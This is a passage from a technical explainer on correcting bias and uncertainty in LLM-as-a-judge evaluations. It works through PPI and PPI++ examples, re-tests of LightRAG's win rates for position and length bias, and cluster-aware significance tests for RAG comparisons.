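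With 1,000 judged answers and 100 labelled ones (60 right and 40 wrong), the corrected score in the example has a standard error of 0.074. The uncorrected score looks more precise, with a standard error of 0.015, but its 95% interval of 65% to 71% doesn't contain the true 60%. Even an unlimited number of judged answers would only reduce the corrected score's standard error to 0.069, since most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 labels.

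Lee and colleagues tested the correction on win rates from Chatbot Arena, with users' votes as the truth and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 trials, they estimated the judge's error rates from 10% of the pairs and corrected its verdicts on the rest. The raw win rates were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

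A team could also ignore the judge and average its human labels. In the example, 100 random labels would give a standard error of 0.049, lower than the corrected score's 0.074. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, even at a true share of 50%, where the judge helps most. None of the seven judges they examined on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to beat the labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval.

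### When the errors differ between systems

Suppose two systems are each right on 60% of questions. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.80 for the baseline's answers and 0.65 for the new system's, perhaps because the new system's wrong answers are longer and more persuasive. The judge will then rate the baseline at 0.54 + 0.08 = 62% and the new system at 0.54 + 0.14 = 68%. With 1,000 questions, even the unpaired formula gives an interval of about 2 to 10 points for the difference, which excludes zero. Asking both systems the same questions controls for difficulty but doesn't remove this bias.

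Correcting each system's score with the judge's error rates for that system gives 60% for both, but this requires labels for both. A team that already has labels for its baseline might reuse the baseline's error rates for the new system. The new system's corrected score would then be (0.68 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 68.6%, which increases its false lead from 6 points to 8.6.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, explains why this happens. When both scores use the same error rates, the specificity cancels out of the difference, and the correction just divides the raw gap by J. That is right if the judge treats both systems alike, because equal error rates shrink a true gap of 10 points to 7 when J is 0.70. If the gap comes from unequal error rates, dividing by J enlarges the mistake. The bias in the new system's corrected score is

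[θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J,

where θ is the new system's true accuracy, the differences are the new system's rates minus the baseline's, and J is the baseline's. In the example, this is [0 − 0.4 × (−0.15)] / 0.70 = 0.086.

Fiedler first simulated two systems with a true gap of five points, setting J to 0.3 for one and varying it for the other. When the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

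The second test used real answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions in mathematics and biology. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler used a third of the questions to estimate the judge's error rates and the rest for the comparison. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

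| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Both corrected with Qwen's error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the raw scores put it well behind Qwen, and correcting both with the same error rates put it further behind. The judge had rejected about 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. Correcting with each model's own error rates no longer ranked Gemma confidently behind, but the interval was too wide to be useful because J was only 0.09 for Gemma.

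Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference and its confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a clear warning against sharing error rates, but one that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing them. The mathematics interval included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a significant difference between two nearly equal models.

Raw comparisons can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large overrated both models by 39 points, but the two errors nearly cancelled, so the raw difference was 2.5 points when the true difference was 2.6. A team that looked only at the difference would have had no reason to suspect that the judge's scores were wrong.

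A judge's errors can even reverse a ranking, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and marks other systems' answers against its own. System A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and system B gets the same 80 plus 15 more, so their true accuracies are 85% and 95%. The judge instead scores A at 95% and B at 85%, because it marks each system wrong only on the extra questions that system got right.

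### Prediction-powered inference for a win rate

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects an average without estimating sensitivity and specificity. People's win rate for a system equals the judge's win rate plus the average difference between people's verdicts and the judge's. A team can estimate the judge's win rate from many pairs that only the judge has assessed, and the average difference from a few pairs that people have assessed as well:

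corrected win rate = (judge's average on N pairs) + (people's average on n other pairs − judge's average on those n pairs).

If the n pairs are a random sample, the judge's two averages have the same expected value, so they cancel on average and leave people's win rate. This is true whatever the judge's bias, so the team doesn't need to know whether it comes from length, position or something else. PPI also works with ties and with verdicts averaged over both answer orders.

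Suppose the judge averages 0.65 on 300 pairs. On 40 more pairs chosen at random, the judge averages 0.66 and people average 0.58. The corrected win rate is 0.65 + (0.58 − 0.66) = 0.57.

The two parts come from different pairs, so their variances add. If the judge's verdicts have a standard deviation of 0.45 and the differences between people's verdicts and the judge's have one of 0.40, the standard error is

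√(0.45²/300 + 0.40²/40) = √(0.0007 + 0.0040) = 0.068.

The corrected 95% interval is 0.57 ± 0.134, or 0.44 to 0.70. It includes 0.5, so people may not prefer the new system. The raw interval from the 300 judged pairs, 0.60 to 0.70, excludes 0.5.

Subtracting the judge's apparent bias of 0.08 but keeping the raw standard error of 0.026 would give an interval of 0.52 to 0.62, which again excludes 0.5. This is wrong because it treats the 0.08 as known exactly, and Arawjo warns against it. The 0.08 comes from 40 pairs and has a standard error of 0.063, so the data don't clearly show that the judge is biased. That isn't a reason to skip the correction, since a bias of 0.15 would also fit the data.

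### The tuned weight and the effective number of labels

If the judge is poor, PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone. The 40 labels in the example have an average of 0.58 and a standard error of 0.47/√40 = 0.074, where 0.47 is the standard deviation of people's verdicts. PPI's standard error is slightly smaller. But if the differences between people's verdicts and the judge's had a standard deviation of 0.55 instead of 0.40, PPI's standard error would be 0.091.

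A refinement called PPI++ solves this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

people's average on n pairs + λ × (judge's average on N pairs − judge's average on n pairs).

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. The most precise weight is

λ = Cov(people, judge) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(judge)].

The three standard deviations give a covariance of (0.47² + 0.45² − 0.40²)/2 = 0.1317. The weight is therefore 0.1317 / (1.133 × 0.2025) = 0.57, and the estimate is 0.58 + 0.57 × (0.65 − 0.66) = 0.574. Its standard error is 0.060, so the interval is 0.46 to 0.69 and still includes 0.5.

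Human labels alone would need about 0.47²/0.060², or 61 pairs, to be equally precise. The 40 labels are therefore worth about 61, which is their effective number. A team can also calculate this from the correlation ρ between people's verdicts and the judge's:

effective number = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/T)],

where T is the total number of pairs, here 340. The correlation is 0.1317 / (0.47 × 0.45) = 0.62, and its square is 0.39. Judging thousands more pairs would raise the effective number only to 65. For the interval around 0.574 to exclude 0.5, the team would need an effective number of about 155, or nearly 100 real labels with this judge.

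Fiedler also applied PPI++ to the multiple-choice questions, with the same total number of labels as the shared correction. In mathematics, it estimated that Gemma was 0.9 points behind, but the interval for Gemma's lead, −8.4 to 5.9, included the true value of 0.3. In biology, it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 narrowly excluded the true lead of 4.8. The judge's verdicts provided so little information about Gemma's biology answers that the estimate for Gemma depended almost entirely on the labelled questions. All of these results come from a single random split of the questions.

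### Reusing old labels

PPI requires labels from the comparison that the team is correcting. Lee and colleagues show that labels from elsewhere can leave the judge's bias uncorrected. For example, if a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, it will score a new system that is right half the time at 60%. If the labels come from an older system that was right 75% of the time, the judge will score that system at 75%. The PPI estimate of the judge's bias is then zero, and the new system's score stays at 60%. The formula based on sensitivity and specificity correctly gives 50%.

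Lee and colleagues recommend that formula partly for this reason. But the formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the old and new systems, which was clearly false for the two models in Fiedler's biology test. Collecting new labels for each comparison is safer, and PPI++ is usually the more precise method with those labels.

Another correction, described in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), builds the judge's error rates into a statistical model and allows them to vary between groups of answers. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared PPI with design-based supervised learning on four sets of short texts. On average, both methods came closer to a reference result than a few expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did better overall, but its performance varied more between data sets, which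 is partly why Arawjo chose PPI for the evalstats software.

### High agreement does not make a significance test safe

Researchers often check a judge against a small human sample, report good agreement, and then run significance tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo simulated this practice with biased judges and no true difference between the groups they scored. On ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a level often described as "almost perfect". The false positive rate fell to the expected 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. The agreement measures for these ratings give partial credit for near misses. On right-or-wrong verdicts, a higher kappa reduced false positives, but the rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

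A noisy judge's random errors can hide its bias. Suppose a bias adds 0.2 points to the new system's average lead over 100 questions. If the differences in score have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 0.2, and the bias alone produces a significant result about 17% of the time. A more precise judge with the same bias might have a standard deviation of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.08. It will agree better with people on single answers but produce a false positive about 71% of the time.

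With real judges' scores, a paired t-test gave false positives in 79% of Arawjo's trials without correction and in 5% with PPI. This test was deliberately harsh, with a different model judging each of the two groups, so 79% is not a typical rate. In simulations with a range of biases, the false positive rate was 15% without correction and 5% with PPI.

Arawjo's study of student essays shows how a careful researcher could be misled. It used 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had scored all of them, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six language models from different providers then scored the essays, and Arawjo averaged the models' scores. On 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, the average had a kappa of 0.66 with the human scores, which researchers usually call "substantial agreement".

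A test for any difference between the four topics gave a p-value of 0.0002 when it used the models' scores for all the essays. Three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly after Holm's correction. The models had overrated essays about being busy by 0.15 points and underrated those about distance learning by 0.06, and 860 essays were enough to make these small errors significant. After correction with PPI, the p-value was 0.31 and no pair of topics differed significantly.

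Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, each with a different random choice of essays to label. The median kappa was 0.63, so the judges would have looked trustworthy most of the time. The corrected test was significant in 5% of the repetitions. The study compared separate groups of essays rather than two answers to the same question, but the same problem arises whenever a judge slightly favours one system's style.

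Bias can also hide a real improvement. In an example with invented data, Arawjo had a judge score feedback on 60 practice interviews from two versions of a system. One version wrote more plainly and briefly, and was truly 1.5 points better out of 25, but the judge favoured longer feedback and put the plainer version 0.08 points behind. Agreement on the labelled sample was 0.83. After people scored both versions for 15 interviews, PPI gave the plainer version a lead of 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The correction changed the conclusion in about 63% of random repetitions, so 15 labelled interviews would often have been too few.

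### Choosing which pairs to label

The labelled pairs must be a random sample. If a team labels only the pairs on which the judge looks wrong, it will overestimate the judge's bias and correct too much. When the judge scores each answer separately, people must label both systems' answers to the same questions, because the correction applies to the difference between the two scores. In Arawjo's simulations, corrected paired tests remained fairly reliable on average when labelling was not random. The t-test's false-positive rate averaged 5.4%, but it reached 22% in the worst case.

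The team should also develop the judge's prompt on data other than the labelled pairs. If the team adjusts the prompt after seeing where the judge disagrees with people on those pairs, the judge will look more accurate on them than on the rest, and PPI will correct too little.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per system, and evalstats does not report corrected results with fewer than 15. Evalstats doesn't yet cover side-by-side win rates, but the equivalent recommendation would be 30 labelled pairs. With few labels, the tuned weight is a noisy estimate, and with 15 to 50 labels PPI++ can do worse than the labels alone. The software therefore resamples the labelled data 800 times and calculates the share of resamples in which the weight is at least 0.5. With 20 labels, it sets the final weight halfway between this share and the original weight, and with more labels the final weight stays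 closer to the original. It also widens the interval to account for uncertainty in the weight. These changes slightly reduce power when the judge is very good.

Perfect agreement on a small sample causes a different problem. If the judge matches people on all 30 labelled pairs, the differences between their labels have a standard deviation of zero, so PPI treats the judge as perfect. Yet a judge that disagrees with people on 9% of pairs would match them on all 30 about 6% of the time. Arawjo suggests that, until the software handles this case, users add two invented items for each system to the labelled set, one where the judge is slightly too generous and one where it is slightly too strict.

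Arawjo also advises aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's labels and human labels, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. At that level, using the judge is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels. Below 0.2, the gain is too small to justify using the judge. Even at 0.4, the absolute gain can be modest. With 30 human labels and 300 judged items, it is equivalent to about 17 more human labels, which a team might collect in an afternoon.

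### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on the gain. However many pairs the judge assesses, it can't multiply the value of the human labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²).

For right-or-wrong verdicts, they showed that no unbiased method can do better than PPI++ with the ideal weight unless it also models how the verdicts depend on the questions. The judge, rather than the choice of correction, therefore limits how well these methods can do.

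Their best-known result is that the judge can at most double the value of the labels when it agrees with the truth no more often than the system under test is right. For example, the limit applies if the system is right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are right 85% of the time. This condition often fails for a win rate. If people prefer the new system on 55% of pairs and the judge agrees with them on 80%, the twofold limit doesn't apply, but the formula with ρ² still does.

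The table shows what the formula implies for a win rate near 50%, if there are no ties and the judge is equally accurate in both directions. The last column starts from the 194 human verdicts needed to detect a true 60:40 split with 80% power:

| Judge's agreement with people | ρ² | Largest possible gain | Labels needed instead of 194 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 1.2 times | 163 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 1.6 times | 124 |
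| 85% | 0.49 | 2.0 times | 99 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 2.8 times | 70 |

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain from using GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench. For some models it approached a factor of two, but it never reached it. On multiple-choice questions, the largest possible gain was often much smaller, and it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. In the earlier PPI studies they review, the gain was rarely more than 50%.

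Agreement predicts the gain only under the table's assumptions. If people prefer one system on most pairs, a judge that picks that system at random, as often as people do, will often agree with them by chance, and its win rate will be correct. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with people's, so they add no information to the human labels.

Dorner and colleagues found that the same labels gave a consistently larger gain when they used the judge's stated probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts, though the gain stayed below a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model under test. Sampling labels separately from different groups of questions may also increase the gain slightly. A larger gain requires a task that is much easier to judge than to perform. Checking a short answer against one passage may be such a task, but choosing the more useful of two long answers probably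 isn't.

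## Re-tests of published comparisons under stricter designs

Researchers can check a published win rate by rerunning the comparison with tighter controls, which doesn't require human labels. If the result changes, any of the new controls could be the cause, so a re-test needs as much scrutiny as the original.

### LightRAG's original protocol

LightRAG uses a language model to build a graph of the entities in a collection and the relations between them. It then retrieves both specific entries and broader themes. In *LightRAG*, Guo, Xia and colleagues (2024) compared the system with four others, including GraphRAG and plain vector retrieval, on four collections of textbook material. They used GraphRAG's method to generate 125 questions per collection.

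GPT-4o-mini compared the answers side by side on comprehensiveness, diversity and empowerment, then named an overall winner. The prompt published with LightRAG tells the judge to choose either Answer 1 or Answer 2 and doesn't offer a tie. These are LightRAG's overall win rates in per cent:

| Opponent | Agriculture | Computer science | Law | Mixed texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vector retrieval | 66.7 | 65.2 | 82.5 | 62.4 |
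| GraphRAG | 56.4 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 48.1 |

The results have no confidence intervals. With 125 independent questions, the 95% interval for the 66.7% would be about 58% to 75%, so that lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The overall results against GraphRAG are all close enough to 50% that there may be no difference, although Guo and colleagues describe LightRAG as significantly better on three of the four collections.

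### Comparing LightRAG with itself

In *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran LightRAG twice on the same questions and had judges compare the two sets of answers. One set had longer answers and always came first in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini preferred that set by 90% to 10%, and four judges from other companies also favoured it. Both sets came from the same system, so the gap doesn't measure retrieval quality.

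The 90% figure combines the effects of order and length. Two runs of one system would normally have similar average lengths, so this is a stress test, and most comparisons will have a smaller bias. Zeng and colleagues also examined the two effects separately. Changing only the order of the answers could produce a gap of more than 30 points between the two sets. When both orders were averaged, a difference of 25 tokens between answers of about 200 tokens could produce a gap of more than 50 points, wider than 75% to 25%.

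This effect is surprisingly large for 25 tokens. In Soumik's experiment with planted differences, the judge that favoured length most had a score equivalent to choosing the longer answer 72% of the time, even though the expansions nearly tripled the length. The longer answers in Zeng and colleagues' study came from ordinary runs, so some may have won because they contained more information.

Under the stricter procedure that Zeng and colleagues designed, LightRAG scored about evenly when compared with itself. This is a useful check on the software, but a judge that chose at random would also pass it. With 100 questions and no ties, two equal systems will usually score between 40% and 60%, so the check could also easily miss a bias of five points.

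### Whether LightRAG always came first

Zeng and colleagues attribute LightRAG's published advantage partly to position bias, because they believe the original evaluation always placed LightRAG's answer before the one from plain retrieval. But Guo and colleagues, who ran that evaluation, state that they alternated the order of the answers.

Two details support Guo and colleagues' claim that they alternated the order of the answers. In the one comparison with GraphRAG that their paper prints in full, LightRAG's answer is Answer 2. The 66.70% win rate also can't come from a single verdict on each of 125 questions, since 83 wins would be 66.4% and 84 would be 67.2%. It probably averages more than one round of judging, as alternating the order would require. The public judging code puts the same system first on every question, but a user could run it a second time with the answers reversed.

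Position bias is therefore a doubtful explanation for LightRAG's original lead. Answer length is a more plausible one, because Zeng and colleagues found that LightRAG's answers were usually longer than those from plain retrieval.

### The stricter comparison

The new procedure used 150 questions, 50 each about single entities, relations between entities and larger parts of a graph. GPT-4o-mini scored both answers from 0 to 5 on comprehensiveness, relevance, empowerment and directness. It scored each pair twice in each order, and the answers tied if their average total scores were equal.

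Zeng and colleagues matched the lengths by having the system with the shorter answer write a new one to a target length. If the two still differed by more than ten words after several attempts, a language model added words to the shorter answer without changing its meaning. This succeeded for 85% of pairs, and they discarded the rest. They ran the whole evaluation 25 times and reported the spread of the results.

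On the agriculture collection, LightRAG won 39.06% of comparisons with plain retrieval, down from the published 66.70%, and 32.33% of comparisons with GraphRAG, down from 56.38%. These figures exaggerate the fall because the original judge had to choose a winner, while the new procedure produced ties in more than 20% of cases for most pairs of systems. If 20% of the comparisons with plain retrieval were ties and each counts as half a win, LightRAG's win rate was about 49%, nearly even with plain retrieval.

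The averages over three collections also suggest that the two systems were close. Plain retrieval's share of wins was less than 8 points higher than LightRAG's, which corresponds to a LightRAG win rate above 46%. With 150 questions, the 95% margin on a win rate can be as wide as ±7 points, so this is weak evidence that plain retrieval is better. Equal performance would still matter to a buyer, because LightRAG used 19,650 tokens per question and plain retrieval used 4,213.

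Some advantages of graph-based retrieval remained in the re-tests. On a collection about music, LightRAG, GraphRAG and a third system, FastGraphRAG, all beat plain retrieval on comprehensiveness, even when answers were matched for length. Plain retrieval also did much worse on questions about larger parts of the graph than on narrower ones. Both results fit Edge and colleagues' original finding that GraphRAG gave more comprehensive answers to broad questions.

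### What else the re-test changed

The fall from 67% to about 49% is too large for chance to explain easily, but Zeng and colleagues changed the questions and criteria along with the controls for bias. The new criteria put LightRAG at a disadvantage because they left out diversity, on which it had its largest published lead over plain retrieval in agriculture (75.9%), and added directness, the criterion on which GraphRAG had lost to vector RAG.

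The new questions are probably better. Zeng and colleagues used both methods to write questions for the first Harry Potter novel. The older method produced "What quantitative methods can predict box office success from dataset analysis?", which no retrieval system could answer from the novel. Forty participants rated how well the text could answer each question, giving the new questions an average of 4.40 out of 5 and the old ones 2.92.

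More than half of the old-style questions were about minor characters from the opening, such as Mr. Dursley. A mistake in the early LightRAG code may help explain this. The code was meant to describe a collection using 1,000 tokens from near the start of each text and 1,000 from near the end, but for any text longer than 3,000 tokens it returns nothing from the end.

Better questions can still favour one system. Guo and colleagues asked only questions that required an understanding of the whole collection, while two thirds of the new questions concern a single entity or relation, where plain retrieval does relatively well. Zeng and colleagues also ran the usual protocol, and LightRAG beat plain retrieval by 72% to 28%. It isn't clear which questions that run used. If it used the new ones, the controls and the new criteria must explain the difference from the stricter test.

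Matching the lengths also changed what the comparison measured, because plain retrieval usually produced the shorter answer and so got a second attempt that its users would not have received. If LightRAG had a 49% win rate on the 85% of pairs that remained, its win rate on all pairs could be anywhere from 42% to 57%, depending on which system would have won the discarded ones.

The 25 runs also added no new questions, so the spread of their results understates the uncertainty. To find out what caused the fall, a researcher could start with the original questions and answers and add one control at a time, for example reversing the answer order, then allowing ties, then matching answer lengths. The win rate after each step would show how much that control mattered.

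### Equal limits from the start

*A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* sets limits before the systems write their answers. It tests GADMEC, a method that searches for a good combination of passages, on 400 questions that require evidence from several scientific papers. Half concern computer science and half materials science.

Every method chose from the same 100 passages and could use up to 2,000 tokens of evidence. GPT-5.4-mini wrote every answer with the same prompt and a 300-token limit, so only the choice of passages differed. Claude Opus 4.7 judged each pair once in a random order, and the published win rates leave out ties.

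Before judging began, the researchers registered four hypotheses, predicting that GADMEC would beat both a greedy method and MMR in each field. The greedy method takes the passages most similar to the question, and MMR also avoids passages that repeat each other. Because there were four tests, the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value had to be below 0.0125.

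The researchers disclosed their departures from the plan in a public log. They had registered Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 100 questions per field, but used Opus 4.7 and 200 questions. Doubling the sample is harmless only if nobody had seen any results beforehand, and readers can ask whether anyone had only because the researchers disclosed the change.

### Why clustered questions carry less information

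The 200 questions in each field came from 10 combinations of research topics, with 20 questions per combination. If GADMEC suits one combination, it may win most of those 20 questions for the same reason. The questions then form a cluster, and treating them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

The design effect measures the loss of information. If each cluster has m questions and the results of two questions in the same cluster have a correlation of ρ, it is

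design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent questions. Suppose a team writes 40 questions from 10 documents, four per document, with a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the 40 questions are equivalent to 40/1.6 = 25 independent ones. The standard error is √1.6 ≈ 1.26 times as large. In the earlier example of 22 wins, 10 losses and 8 ties, the larger standard error would raise the t-test's p-value from 0.03 to about 0.1.

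The 125 questions in each of the GraphRAG and LightRAG question sets come from 25 invented tasks. If results for questions from the same task had a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8, and the 125 questions would provide about as much information as 69 independent ones. LightRAG's published win rate of 66.7% would still be significantly above 50%, but many smaller leads in such evaluations would be less convincing.

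A team can reduce the problem by writing fewer questions per document and using more documents. Forty questions from 40 unrelated documents would have a design effect of 1.

### The cluster sign-flip test

The cluster sign-flip test is a permutation test that reverses the results of whole clusters instead of single questions. The analyst subtracts losses from wins within each cluster, adds up the differences, and counts how many combinations of signs give a total at least as far from zero as the observed one. With 10 clusters there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, few enough for a computer to check them all.

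Here are two invented evaluations, each with 10 clusters of 20 questions, 118 wins and 82 losses:

| | Wins minus losses in each cluster | Combinations at least as extreme | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation 1 | 8, 6, 6, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, −2 | 10 of 1,024 | 0.01 |
| Evaluation 2 | 16, 14, 10, 8, 4, 2, −2, −4, −4, −8 | 232 of 1,024 | 0.23 |

A binomial test, which treats all 200 questions as independent coin tosses, gives p = 0.013 for both evaluations. In the first evaluation, the new system leads in nine clusters, so its advantage would probably extend to new topics. The result of the second evaluation depends heavily on a few topics, and another 10 topics might easily favour the baseline.

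The number of clusters limits how small the p-value can be. With 10 clusters, the smallest possible two-sided value is 2/1,024, or 0.002. With five, it is 2/32, or 0.06, so a team with questions about only five documents could never get a significant result from this test, however many questions it wrote.

### Four significant results or one

*A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* reports that a binomial test would have made all four registered comparisons look significant, but only one was significant after allowing for clusters. That result also had to pass the Bonferroni correction, which the table shows as a separate step. The binomial p-values are approximate and assume about 195 decisive pairs per comparison, which fits the published percentages.

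| GADMEC against | Field | Win rate | Binomial test | Cluster sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Computer science | 57.4% | 0.045 | 0.059 |
| Greedy | Materials science | 58.9% | 0.016 | 0.039 |
| MMR | Computer science | 60.1% | 0.006 | 0.008 |
| MMR | Materials science | 61.7% | 0.001 | 0.023 |

Allowing for clusters reduces the number of significant results from four to three at the ordinary threshold of 0.05, and from two to one at the threshold of 0.0125, which is corrected for multiple tests. Together, the two adjustments remove three of the four results, one because of clustering and two because of the correction.

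The researchers registered one-sided tests using a bootstrap that resampled whole clusters. Two comparisons, both against MMR, passed the corrected threshold under that method. Their final count used a different bootstrap designed for small numbers of clusters. Its p-values appear to be two-sided, because they were also small in some comparisons that GADMEC lost. The switch made it harder for GADMEC, the researchers' own method, to succeed, so it doesn't suggest that they were looking for a favourable result.

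The clustering seems to have been weak. GADMEC's win rate had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points between combinations of topics, and chance alone would produce about 11 points with 20 independent questions in each. The design effect is therefore roughly (12/11)² = 1.2, so the 200 questions give about as much information as 170 independent ones. This is a rough estimate, and the cluster tests also account for the uncertainty in estimating variation from just 10 clusters. Other sets of questions could have much stronger clustering.

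### Other ways the result could change

The researchers had DeepSeek V4 Pro judge the four registered comparisons again, along with two others. Its win rates were within five points of the first judge's and favoured the same system each time. However, a version of GADMEC that also used keywords beat ordinary keyword search in computer science by 57% to 43% with Claude as the judge (p = 0.0007), but its win rate with DeepSeek was 52%, which is too close to even to show an advantage with 200 questions.

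The choice of baseline mattered more. The original GADMEC beat both the greedy method and MMR but lost to keyword search in both fields, with a win rate of about 39% in materials science. Keyword search was the strongest competitor, but it was not part of the four registered comparisons.

Equal limits also didn't make the answers equally long. Among pairs whose lengths differed by at most 200 characters, GADMEC's win rate against the greedy method fell from 57.4% to 50.0% in computer science and from 58.9% to 56.1% in materials science. The 95% intervals, about 40% to 60% and 46% to 65%, are too wide to tell whether length explains the advantage. Matching by length keeps the original answers, unlike Zeng and colleagues' rewriting, but it uses fewer questions and leaves out cases where better evidence led to a much longer answer.

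### Rankings under different judging protocols

Small differences between systems are the most likely to change when the judging protocol does. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested about 450 configurations of RAG systems and selected four for a closer comparison. GPT-5.1 scored each answer separately for faithfulness to the retrieved passages. These are the averages over three runs, on a scale from 0 to 1:

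| Configuration | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Max-Reliable | 0.916 |
| Balanced | 0.911 |
| Standard | 0.739 |
| Speed | 0.524 |

Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge shifted the scores by about 0.08, but Levy and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same. A shift of that size could easily reverse the first two places if it affected one configuration more than the other, but it couldn't close the 0.17 gap between Balanced and Standard. The broad grouping is therefore more dependable than the exact order.

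Agreement on single answers was much weaker. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 220 answers that GPT-5.1 had already scored, and the two models' scores had a correlation of only 0.44. For about half of the answers, the two scores were within 0.10 of each other.

The ranking can also depend on which answer the judge sees. In another experiment, Levy and colleagues scored the answers that each system wrote, then had a model write new answers from the same passages with a common prompt. All three systems below checked and revised their own answers, and two of them also tried to correct poor search results:

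| System | Its own answers | Answers with a common prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No search correction | 0.895 | 0.651 |
| Search correction with web access | 0.867 | 0.595 |
| Search correction without web access | 0.750 | 0.726 |

The system that scored lowest on its own answers scored highest with the common prompt. The experiment used only 43 questions, so chance may explain part of the change.

The common prompt also removed a large difference in a related test. Sixteen versions of a system that checked its own answers scored 0.83 to 0.91 for faithfulness, but only 0.54 to 0.69 with the common prompt. A system without such checks scored 0.64 with that prompt. The benefit of checking seems to come from how the system writes and revises its answer, which the common prompt replaces. Scoring answers written with the common prompt is therefore a reasonable way to compare retrieved passages, but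 a team choosing a complete system should judge the answers its users will see.

The size of the document collection can also change which configuration scores higher. Levy and colleagues measured how well each configuration ranked relevant documents, using existing relevance labels instead of a language model judge. With about 5,000 documents, Standard scored 0.510 and Balanced 0.504. With 200,000, Balanced led 0.491 to 0.432 (p = 0.003). That p-value comes from three runs on the same questions, so it doesn't show whether the lead would hold on new ones.
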